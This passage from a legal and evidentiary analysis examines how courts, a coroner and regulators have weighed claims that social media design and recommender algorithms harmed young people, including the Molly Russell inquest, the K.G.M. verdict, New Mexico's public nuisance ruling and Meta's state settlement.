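Gonzalez Rogers faced the Section 230 problem earlier and answered it feature by feature. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, she held that Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, placed a "fairly significant limitation" on the school districts' claims. She also ruled out allegations in which unforeseeable acts by other people broke the chain between the companies and the harm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which she issued on 9 February, lists the features on each side of the line. These are the main ones:

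| Features that could support a claim | Features that could not |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks | Algorithms that promote addictive use |
| Weak parental controls and notifications | No default limits on the length or frequency of sessions |
| No optional limits on the length or frequency of sessions | No blocks during school hours or late at night |
| Obstacles to closing an account | A feed with no beginning or end |
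| Filters that alter people's appearance, and edited images without labels | Notifications timed and clustered to promote addiction |

Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on Section 230 is the most important in the federal litigation for claims that a recommender algorithm harmed someone, though it does not concern evidence. The companies' own research provides more information about ranking, including how much it increases time in the app, than about most of the features in the left-hand column. Even so, a school district could not base its claim on ranking, however good the data were. But Gonzalez Rogers declined to hold that Section 230 blocks claims that the companies failed to warn of known addiction risks from any of their features, including ranking.

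The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, took a very different view of recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's For You feed had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a dangerous challenge, and she died attempting it. The trial judge dismissed her mother's lawsuit under Section 230, which covers only information that somebody else provides. The Third Circuit revived much of the suit. Weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that a recommendation Nylah had not asked for was therefore TikTok's own speech, but suggested that the answer might differ if she had found the video by searching.

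If other courts follow *Anderson*, audits of what an algorithm recommends will become central evidence, because the claim will concern the recommendation itself. But the decision does not bind courts in California. The Supreme Court had also declined to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which may describe much of TikTok's. A company whose recommendations count as its own speech can argue that the First Amendment protects them. Anderson's mother would still have to prove that the recommendation contributed to the death, since the appeals court decided only that she could try.

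### Inferring cause from circumstantial evidence

The February 2026 order concerned the Breathitt County School District in rural Kentucky, whose suit was the first federal bellwether, a test case chosen to guide the many similar ones. The companies asked for summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Breathitt sued for what social media had cost its schools, not for injuries to its pupils, so even a complete victory would not have established that a platform caused self-harm.

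Kentucky uses the substantial factor test and lets a jury infer a cause from circumstantial evidence if the inference is probable, not merely possible. In Breathitt's case, internal documents and experts indicated that the permitted features encouraged compulsive use, surveys and staff described compulsive use among its pupils, and further testimony linked that use to lost teaching time. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could connect these pieces of evidence.

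Age checks are the clearest example. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of Breathitt's sixth graders, most of whom are 11 or 12, said they checked social media every couple of minutes. The platforms' minimum age is 13, so a jury could infer that proper checks would have kept these children off the platforms and prevented the compulsive use. That inference assumes the checks work, and Australia's experience suggests they may not. Most of the under-16s surveyed there were still using restricted platforms three months after its age limit began.

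The inference about time limits is weaker. A school district may complain that a platform offered no adequate optional limits, but not that it failed to impose default limits, which might have cut use. Breathitt's evidence included a Meta projection that more than 99% of teenage Instagram users would not use its time-limiting tool. A better optional tool would have changed little unless it had greatly increased the share of teenagers who used it.

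The companies also objected that Breathitt's losses had no clear connection to any one platform or feature. The district valued lost staff time at $2.2 million to $3.0 million, and put the cost of monitoring software, phone storage, property damage and similar items at about $64,500. The figure for teachers came from a survey that asked how many minutes a day they lost to "social media" in general, going back to 2014. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Kentucky law requires a substantial cause, not a sole one, so Breathitt did not have to separate the effects of permitted and barred features. Each company's platform was among the most popular with teenagers, and pupils used all of them, so a jury could divide the blame among the companies.

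A scientist would ask what the pupils would otherwise have done. In the 2020 trial, adults who left Instagram spent about as much extra time on other apps as they had saved. If Breathitt's pupils had done the same, better controls on one platform would have moved the distraction to other platforms, and only controls on all the platforms might have given the teachers their time back.

No jury weighed this evidence. All four companies settled with Breathitt in May 2026, weeks before the trial, according to Law360.

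### Federal rulings on experts from both sides

Before the settlement, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on many of the experts for the Breathitt trial, admitting much of the claimants' evidence on general causation. She also refused to block six experts on the disruption and costs to schools, as Eslinger reported in *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial* (2026).

Some of the companies' experts fared worse. On 30 March 2026 she excluded three opinions by two of them, and Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) describes the ruling as barring expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children. A defendant can win without such testimony because the claimant has to prove harm. Claiming that social media isn't harmful is also harder to defend than arguing that harm is unproven, since even Ferguson's meta-analysis, the pooled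 result most favourable to the companies, could not rule out a small harm.

In Los Angeles in July 2026, Kuhl limited a defence expert because of timing rather than the quality of the science. She barred Snap from using parts of a late report because the claimant had no fair chance to respond, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026).

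### Cases in which judges kept experts out

Judge Cote, of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, excluded all of the acetaminophen families' general-causation experts. Each was "eminently qualified", according to *Trio of Tylenol Product-Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping* (2024), an article from the corporate law firm Winston & Strawn. Cote looked closely at how the experts had chosen and combined their studies, the kind of scrutiny the 2023 amendment encourages.

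The social media companies wanted a similar early test. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 8* records their request for early deadlines to challenge the general-causation experts in the personal injury cases. Successful challenges could have ended thousands of claims before any argument about individual claimants.

A closer comparison is a case in San Francisco, in the same federal district as Gonzalez Rogers's court. Parents there blamed lead and arsenic in baby food for their children's autism and ADHD. No study had tested whether baby food, or any food, can cause either condition, so the parents' experts relied on studies of lead and arsenic from any source. In early 2026 the judge found that the experts had not shown this inference to be reliable and excluded some, but not all, of their opinions, as Mealey's *Causation Experts Limited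 In MDL Alleging Toxins In Baby Food* (2026) reports.

Social media experts have to extrapolate less, because researchers have studied teenagers using the products themselves. They have more difficulty supporting specific claims. Inferring the effect of endless scrolling from studies of hours spent on social media is like inferring the effect of lead in baby food from studies of lead in general. In both cases, the experts know something about the broad exposure but have little data on the part for which the defendant may be liable. Inferring effects on suicide from depression scores requires a second extrapolation of the same kind.

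### Whether judges left too much to juries

Lawyers who defend companies have criticised the federal rulings in particular. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarises an article by three of the firm's lawyers, who argue that Gonzalez Rogers treated questions of reliability as matters for the jury, the mistake that the 2023 amendment was meant to correct. The companies had argued that the experts relied on general research about social media, stretched its findings, neglected other explanations and did not connect their opinions to particular features or harms. The lawyers contrast her decision with stricter rulings elsewhere, including one in the litigation over contaminated valsartan, a blood pressure drug.

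At a hearing in January 2026, she told the companies' lawyers that the case posed "classic" factual disputes for a jury, as Atkins reported in *Social Media Cos. Fight Uphill To End Schools' Addiction MDL* (2026). She was hearing arguments on summary judgment, where disputes of fact are supposed to go to a jury. Her remark would be a poor answer to an objection under Rule 702, which requires the judge to decide for herself whether an expert's method is reliable.

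Kuhl's ruling contains the best answer to the critics. She quoted the view in *Garner* that judges should let the adversarial process test experts who have good grounds, rather than exclude them for fear that jurors cannot handle complex science. She repeatedly told the companies that cross-examination was the remedy. The companies can show jurors the National Academies report, Bagot's earlier doubts and the Icelandic researchers' caveats, and can call their own experts.

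This answer defends Kuhl better than it defends Gonzalez Rogers, because Kuhl was applying California law. Many of her conclusions depend on the companies' failure to show something, such as that the platforms were too different to study together. Under Rule 702, the claimants would have had to show that treating the platforms alike was reliable. The same evidence could therefore be admitted in Kuhl's court and excluded in federal court without either judge misjudging the science.

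A federal judge who applied Rule 702 strictly could reasonably have admitted some of the experts' opinions and excluded others. Randomised trials support the opinion that using some platforms can slightly worsen symptoms of depression, at least in adults. Very little direct evidence supports the opinion that a particular design feature can lead a teenager to self-harm. Excluding every opinion would have kept sound evidence from jurors, but when all of them are admitted, the stronger opinion can make the weaker one seem more credible.

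General-causation experts cannot tell jurors what harmed a particular claimant. On that question, Kuhl has allowed doctors to give opinions they formed while treating the young people, according to MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026).

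## Deciding what harmed one person: the Russell inquest and the K.G.M. trial

An expert on general causation can testify that social media is capable of harming teenagers, but someone must still decide whether it harmed a particular teenager. The two best-documented decisions came from a London coroner in 2022 and a Los Angeles jury in 2026. The coroner found that online posts, some of them chosen by algorithms, contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. The jury found that the companies' negligence in designing or running Instagram and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman known as K.G.M. But the judge had told jurors not to hold the companies liable for other users' posts or for recommending them.

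### Ruling causes in and out

Doctors who testify about one patient often use a method that American courts call differential diagnosis. The doctor lists the plausible causes of the patient's condition, eliminates those that don't fit the patient's history, and attributes the condition to what is left. A cause belongs on the list only if separate evidence shows that it can produce the condition, so claimants must first establish general causation.

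The method works well for an illness with a few distinct causes that a doctor can test for. A blood test can rule out a virus as the cause of liver failure, but no test can rule out family conflict or inherited risk as a cause of depression. Many people also become depressed for no identifiable reason, so eliminating every known cause but one doesn't prove that the last one is responsible.

Causes can also work together. Suppose that researchers follow four groups of 1,000 girls who are alike except for two exposures, and that neither exposure protects anyone. The numbers are invented:

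| Exposure | Girls who become depressed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Heavy social media use only | 75 |
| Violence at home only | 100 |
| Both | 200 |

Of the 200 depressed girls who had both exposures, 100 would have become depressed even without social media, so it contributed to the other 100 cases, or 50%. Without the violence, 75 would have become depressed, so it contributed to 125 cases, or 62.5%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because some girls would not have become depressed without both exposures. So a defence lawyer who proves that violence harmed a girl with both exposures hasn't shown that social media didn't.

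Doctors can sometimes test a suspected cause by removing it. If a rash fades when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when she starts again, the drug is probably responsible. A depressed teenager can stop using Instagram too, but depression can come and go on its own, so her recovery would be weaker evidence. The test is impossible after a death.

### The evidence about Molly Russell

Molly Russell, from Harrow, London, died in November 2017. Her family told the inquest that she had become quieter and more withdrawn over the previous year but had seemed brighter in her last couple of months, according to *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), an account by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day.

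The inquest had data that most studies lack. In her last six months Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, and 2,100 of them, about one in eight, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded. That is 11 to 12 such posts a day. The count covers only posts she responded to, so it doesn't show what share of her feed was about these subjects. It also doesn't show how many of the posts she found by searching or by following accounts.

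The emails Pinterest sent her are clearer evidence of recommendation. Some suggested posts about depression that she might like. Pinterest had presumably inferred this interest from her earlier activity, but she hadn't asked for the emails.

The family struggled to get the records. Leigh Day says Meta handed over more than 1,200 of the Instagram posts only in August 2022, less than a month before the hearings and nearly five years after Molly's death.

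Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, testified that the vast majority of the posts Molly had viewed were safe, but accepted that two of those shown at the inquest broke Instagram's rules. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted in his testimony that his site had not been safe when Molly used it. Their disagreement is more relevant to how responsibly the companies behaved than to what caused Molly's death, because posts that break no rule may still do harm in large numbers.

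The coroner's independent expert, the child psychiatrist Navin Venugopal, did address cause. He said the material would certainly have affected Molly and made her feel more hopeless, and that looking at it had put her health at risk. He also said it had disturbed his own sleep for weeks. This shows how distressing the material was, though an adult viewing it for work may react differently from a depressed 14-year-old who chose to save it.

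The family's barrister, Oliver Sanders, argued that the language of the posts appeared in Molly's own notes "almost word for word" and had "shaped her actions" (O'Sullivan, 2022, *Social media and online suicide content contributed to Molly Russell's death*). Population studies cannot provide this kind of detail. If the phrases came from the posts, Molly had absorbed them, but someone who already feels hopeless may save posts because they express her feelings, and then borrow their words.

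### What the coroner concluded

Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for north London, sent his findings to the government and the companies in October 2022 in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. He found that the platforms' algorithms had led, in some circumstances, to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, and that some of this material was "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". He found that these periods were likely to have had a negative effect on her if they involved posts about self-harm, suicide or depression. He concluded that the material she viewed had probably worsened her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

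Walker therefore addressed all three links between an algorithm and self-harm, but he was most cautious about the algorithm. His conclusion about the death covers all the harmful content Molly viewed, however it reached her, and he didn't estimate how much of it she would have seen without recommendations. So the inquest is stronger evidence that online posts contributed to her death than that a recommender algorithm did.

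The threshold is also low, because a coroner needs only to be more than 50% sure that something made a more than trivial contribution to the death. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023 that this test applies to suicide, according to St John's Chambers' *A review on causation* (2024). One lesson of a High Court judgment, according to the UK Inquest Law Blog, is that statistics alone do not prove the cause of one death. Surveys of teenagers would not have been enough for Walker to reach his conclusion without evidence about Molly herself.

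Walker had no power to decide whether Meta or Pinterest was legally to blame. An inquest establishes who died, and how, when and where. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for coroners, *Conclusions* (2025), tells them to avoid language that appears to determine civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. They may still record, in neutral terms, acts that probably contributed to a death. Molly's father, Ian Russell, said afterwards that technology platforms had been "formally held responsible" for a child's death. That goes further than the inquest did in law, since Walker found no breach of duty and ordered no compensation.

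He also declined to record the death as suicide, saying that it "would not be safe" to do so, the BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict* reports. A coroner can record suicide only if they find that the person probably intended to die, and Walker's wording suggests that he wasn't satisfied that Molly did. He formally concluded that she died from self-harm while depressed and harmed by what she had seen online. The judiciary's website nevertheless lists his report under "Suicide", so a count of suicides based on those categories would include a death that he did not classify as one.

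### K.G.M.'s history and the rival explanations

K.G.M. was 20 when her case against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, reached a jury. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told jurors that as a child she was on social media "all day long", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

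K.G.M. blamed her compulsive use on endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). She said this compulsion led to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She also sought damages for self-harm.

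According to an analysis by practising lawyers (Thomson Reuters, 2026), the central dispute was whether the platforms' design or K.G.M.'s own life and background caused her injuries. K.G.M. had encountered domestic abuse as a young child, which can make mental illness more likely. Because she also used YouTube in early childhood, the order of events does little to separate the effects of the two.

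The companies also argued that other users' posts, not the design, had harmed her. Google maintained that YouTube was not social media in the way Instagram was. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The question is reasonable for most products, but it is a weak answer to a claim of compulsion because compulsive users continue despite the harm.

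The companies had asked Judge Kuhl to end the case before trial. Her November ruling refusing that request (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025) shows how K.G.M.'s lawyers tried to connect general research with their client's history. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot gave the opinion that features such as autoplay can cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. reported. K.G.M. testified that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, that endless scrolling had harmed her, and that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression.

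K.G.M. can't observe the childhood she would have had without these apps, so her testimony about what she did and felt is better evidence than her opinion about why. Medical notes made before a lawsuit are particularly useful because nobody wrote them with a trial in mind. Notes that don't mention social media help the defence, although the doctor may never have asked about it.

### What the jurors decided

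Kuhl instructed the jury that a company was not liable for allowing other users' content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. Jurors could consider only harm from the design or operation of the platforms. These instructions appear in Calvert's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute article that criticises the verdict.

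On 25 March 2026, after more than a week of deliberation, jurors answered yes to all seven questions about each company, by ten votes to two, according to Good Morning America. A civil verdict in California requires nine of the twelve jurors. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) differ only in the names. Jurors found that each company was negligent in the "design or operation" of its platform and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that each company should have warned of a danger to minors and that its failure to do so was a substantial factor in the harm.

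Neither verdict form mentions recommendations, endless scrolling or any other feature. The jury didn't have to say which features were to blame, or which of K.G.M.'s conditions they had worsened. The verdict is therefore not a finding that a recommender algorithm harmed her, and it doesn't show that jurors connected a design feature with self-harm.

Calvert writes that the jury found other users' content was not what harmed K.G.M., but the verdict forms included no question about that. Jurors had to exclude any harm from such content, so they could have reached the same verdict while believing that posts had also harmed her.

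Jurors put K.G.M.'s damages at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required these two percentages to add up to 100 and had no line for her family, her genes, TikTok or Snap. The 70% is therefore Meta's share of whatever harm jurors attributed to the two companies, not its share of all the causes of her depression.

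The jurors also found "clear and convincing" evidence that Meta and Google had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. That stricter standard of proof applied to the companies' conduct, not to whether they had caused K.G.M.'s illness. Meta had to pay $4.2 million of the $6 million total and Google $1.8 million.

### The challenge to the verdict

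On 9 June, Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she also noted the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content.

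Meta and YouTube had both appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Much of the appeal will concern Section 230 and free speech. The scholar Eric Goldman argues that a platform consists of other people's posts, and that its configuration is an editorial decision about how to present them. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* argues that not every design decision is protected this way.

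Kuhl's distinction is workable in law, because a person can lose sleep to endless scrolling whether the posts are about cooking or despair. It is less convincing as a description of cause. Autoplay would not hold people's attention if the next video were always dull, so its effect depends partly on the algorithm that selects that video. If jurors blamed autoplay, they may have attributed to it some of the recommender algorithm's effect.

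If the appeal court reverses the verdict because of Section 230, its decision will not be evidence about whether the apps harmed K.G.M. An upheld verdict would be only slightly more informative, because appeal judges consider whether jurors had enough evidence to reach their conclusion, not whether it was correct.

The next trial in Los Angeles, set for 27 July, never took place. The claimant, a 15-year-old boy from Florida, settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta without payment. His lawyers cited the overall success of the litigation and his worries about a gruelling trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Jury selection for another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in late October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. The claimants in that case also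 blame features such as endless scrolling.

### Vulnerability and the counterfactual

Neither decision treated the young person's earlier troubles as a full explanation for the harm. Walker wrote that Molly was "already suffering with a depressive illness" and vulnerable because of her age. He found that the posts had made her worse, but did not find that they had caused her depression. K.G.M.'s jurors could accept that abuse had damaged her and still find against the companies, because a substantial factor need not be the only one. Negligence law also generally protects unusually vulnerable people, so a company can't escape liability by showing that a less vulnerable teenager would not have been harmed.

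A history of illness or abuse still makes it harder to judge what would have happened without social media. A very vulnerable teenager may be more easily harmed by a bleak feed, but she is also more likely to have come to harm anyway. In the invented example above, violence at home doubled the number of girls who would have become depressed without social media, from 50 to 100 in every 1,000.

Walker had to decide only whether the posts had contributed to Molly's death, not whether she would have lived without them. Her father made the stronger claim that she would probably still be alive if the content had been safe. The evidence at the inquest is stronger for a contribution than for her father's claim, because her depression might have worsened for other reasons.

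Jurors in the K.G.M. trial had to consider two counterfactuals. For the design claim, they had to imagine K.G.M. using Instagram and YouTube without the negligently designed features. For the warning claim, they had to imagine what her family would have done if the companies had told them of the danger. Her mother, who learned about the risks from a television programme long after K.G.M. had started using the apps, testified that she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone".

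The companies argued that no warning would have changed K.G.M.'s behaviour and that the content, not the scrolling, kept her watching, according to LexBlog. Her mother's answer is more relevant to a nine-year-old, since a parent decides whether a child that age has a phone. But it is easy to be sure in hindsight, and many parents who have heard such warnings still buy their children phones. Taking away the phone would have removed the design features, but also her contact with friends through it and any comfort she found online. A jury could reasonably accept the warning claim without learning much about the effect of endless scrolling.

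### From one person to others

A sound finding that a product harmed one person (specific causation) implies that the product can cause that harm (general causation). But jurors in the K.G.M. trial relied partly on experts on general causation to decide what had happened to her, so citing the verdict as new proof that social media causes depression would count the experts' evidence twice.

The inquest provides more independent evidence about delivery. Molly's emails and account records show that a 14-year-old could receive posts about depression that she hadn't requested, and showing this doesn't require a counterfactual. Audits have since found the same pattern on test accounts. We can't tell from the inquest how many children received such posts without requesting them, or how many of those children were harmed by them.

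Courts that decide cases one at a time can also be wrong about a whole group. Suppose 1,000 claimants have had depression, and for each of them the probability that a platform made the difference is 55%. If jurors judge this correctly and know nothing else that distinguishes the claimants, all 1,000 win, although 450 would have been depressed anyway. If the probability is 16%, all 1,000 lose, although the platform made the difference for 160. Evidence about each person's history is meant to identify the claimants for whom the platform made the difference, but for depression it can rarely do so with confidence. The substantial-factor test helps claimants by requiring only a material contribution, but it also makes it harder to infer from a verdict how many people were harmed.

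The cases that reach a jury are not typical either. People who sue are generally more seriously ill than other users. A company may settle a case it expects to lose, claimants and their lawyers may drop weak ones, and some claimants may be too unwell or too young to go through a trial. Each later claimant must still show that the platforms harmed them. A run of verdicts on either side would be better evidence of which cases went to trial than of the risk to an ordinary teenager.

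## What regulators and state governments have had to prove

The jurors in the K.G.M. trial had to decide what had harmed one young woman, but public authorities rarely have to show what harmed a particular person. A state government can sue a company for misleading the state's residents, and a regulator can penalise a company for ignoring a danger, without identifying anyone the product injured. Some of these claims require no evidence about mental health, while others require evidence about a whole population.

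| Type of claim | What the authority has to show | Evidence of harm to health |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection (US states) | The company misled people or treated them unfairly | Helps to show what the company hid, but nobody need have been injured |
| Children's privacy (US) | The company knowingly collected data from under-13s without their parents' consent | Not needed |
| Public nuisance (New Mexico) | The company contributed substantially to an unreasonable interference with public health or other public rights | Needed, but for the population |
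| Digital Services Act (EU) | The company failed to assess or reduce a foreseeable risk | Enough to show that the risk is real |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | The company failed to take proportionate steps to keep certain posts from children | Not needed for the posts Parliament has listed |

### What official reviews concluded

In 2019 the UK's chief medical officers reviewed the research on screen use. They found associations with poor mental health but no proof that screens caused it, and advised families and companies to take precautions anyway.

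The US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health spokesperson, used stronger language in a 2023 advisory, writing that excessive use of social media "can harm children and adolescents by disrupting important healthy behaviors". He was more cautious about design, writing that features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and recommender algorithms have "the potential to encourage excessive use". He concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether social media was safe enough for children.

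The advisory's best-known statistic is that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health. It comes from a cohort study by Riehm and colleagues, which found a smaller ratio, 1.6, for anxiety, depression and similar problems on their own.

The National Academies' report, published later in 2023, did not find proof that social media affects adolescents at the population level. It listed other proposed explanations for teenagers' worsening mental health, such as gun violence, poverty and isolation. The report is compatible with the Surgeon General's review because inconclusive evidence shows neither that social media is safe, which the Surgeon General asked, nor that it is harmful, which the National Academies asked.

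In 2026 the Surgeon General issued another advisory, on screen use in general. Judge Bryan Biedscheid quoted it in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The advisory describes screens as "most likely to harm" children when companies design them to increase use, and gives algorithmic feeds as an example. It also recommends that companies eliminate recommender algorithms designed to maximise screen time. That recommendation goes well beyond the published experiments, none of which has shown that removing a recommender algorithm improves teenagers' mental health.

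### Deception without an injured person

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing the company of deceptive and unfair conduct in designing and running its products. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state's lawyers avoided suing Meta as a publisher because of Section 230.

The first phase of the trial, before a jury, concerned the state's Unfair Practices Act. Biedscheid told jurors to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used them if properly informed. In March 2026 the jurors settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

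The counterfactual in the instruction is about whether a girl would have used Instagram if Meta had warned her, not whether she would have become ill without it. The total therefore includes girls who would have stayed off the app if warned, even if they enjoyed it and came to no harm, and leaves out girls whom it made depressed but who would have joined anyway. This means 75,000 is not an estimate of how many children Meta harmed. News reports nevertheless described the verdict as a finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health, and the jurors may well have believed that it had.

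Tennessee also accused Meta of breaking the state's Consumer Protection Act by concealing internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers and offering dangerous features without a warning, according to JURIST's *Tennessee takes Meta to trial over Instagram addiction allegations* (2026). The attorney general told jurors that despite what Meta's employees had learned from their research, the public "warning never came" (Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*).

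Meta's internal documents are direct evidence for a claim like this, but a state also has to show that the company knew something worth disclosing, so both sides still argued about the science. Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told* reports a psychologist's testimony that social media was a challenging presence in the lives of 15% to 20% of his patients. The state settled on 26 August 2026, ending the trial before the jury gave a verdict (CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026)).

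### Public nuisance in New Mexico

The second phase of the New Mexico trial, on public nuisance, did require proof of harm. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public, such as the right to clean air. Courts have applied the idea to smoky junkyards, polluted rivers and, in California, lead paint. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* describes the use of public nuisance law against Meta as the first of its kind.

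Biedscheid decided this phase himself and ruled against Meta on 6 August 2026. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

Under New Mexico law, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, but it must be a "significant link". Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing factor in the state's youth mental health crisis. He accepted that abuse, poverty and other companies' apps also contributed, but held that this did not excuse Meta.

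The most specific evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science who testified for the state. He used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils, adjusted for the other factors it recorded, together with published research. He estimated what share of the children with each problem would not have had it without social media:

| Problem | Share Ward attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
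| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Too little sleep | 15% |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |

If 26 of every 100 depressed pupils would otherwise have been well, social media raised the number of depressed pupils from 74 to 100, or by 35%. Facebook's arrival at American colleges raised the share of students with depression by only about 8%. Teenagers on today's apps could be more vulnerable than students on early Facebook, but the gap is wide and may also reflect the survey's design. The survey questioned pupils only once, so it could not show whether depression or heavy use came first.

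Meta's economist, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis, but Biedscheid found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. Three other defence experts testified that the studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. Biedscheid called their approach too restrictive and preferred experts who had considered the evidence as a whole.

He also wrote that he would have reached the same conclusion without the percentages, because more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were the "highly probable result" of Meta's methods for holding attention. That is a judgment about how the product works, not a measurement, and it doesn't mention self-harm. On self-harm, the ruling relies on witnesses such as Jean Twenge, who testified that social media is a substantial factor in self-harm and suicide at the population level.

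The evidence about the algorithm was strongest on sexual exploitation. In a 2019 document, Meta's staff reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to people it classed as groomers belonged to teenagers. The recommendation itself introduces the adult to the child, so nobody has to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the posts. A witness for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children testified that the effects of online exploitation on a child can include suicide.

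### An order that left the ranking alone

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment, and to adopt protections for children in New Mexico for five years. Meta must stop recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected to, hide like counts by default, stop most notifications at night and during school, and limit each child to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta said it would appeal.

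The judge found that ranked recommendations could create "harmful feedback loops", but he ordered no change to how Meta ranks posts. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also did not restrict autoplay or endless scrolling, for similar legal reasons and because restricting only Meta could drive its users to competitors.

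The remedy therefore follows the law more closely than the evidence. Hiding like counts was legally safe, but Meta's own experiment had found that it did not change overall well-being. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, reported that Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, supported the rule on like counts but regretted that the order left out the other features. They also quoted Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who said the evidence for each feature would be weaker "tested one by one", because the combination matters most. If she is right, an order that changes a few features may achieve less than the evidence for all of them together suggests.

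### The Oakland trial and the settlement

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first to go to trial, in Oakland on 18 August 2026, before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She had planned to seat an eight-member advisory jury to help her decide the claims (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL*).

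The states relied on consumer protection laws and the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). California's consumer laws let the attorney general seek penalties for statements likely to deceive the public, without proof that anyone believed them or was harmed by them. COPPA requires even less evidence about health. In June, Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Meta had not met the law's requirements on parental notice and consent, if the law applied. Whether it applied depended partly on what Meta knew about users under 13, so the states could have won that claim without testimony from psychologists.

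Penalties in such cases depend on the number of violations, which can be very large for a product with millions of users. Meta calculated that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion and called that sum "untethered to any claimed violation", as Education Week (2026) reported. Legal experts thought a penalty that large was very unlikely.

On 26 August, before Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had finished testifying, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, after pressing the lawyers on its details at a hearing (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta will pay over ten years, but about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching sums (Ortutay and Chan, 2026,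 *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

The main changes for teenagers, which JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* sets out, are:

- a limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined;
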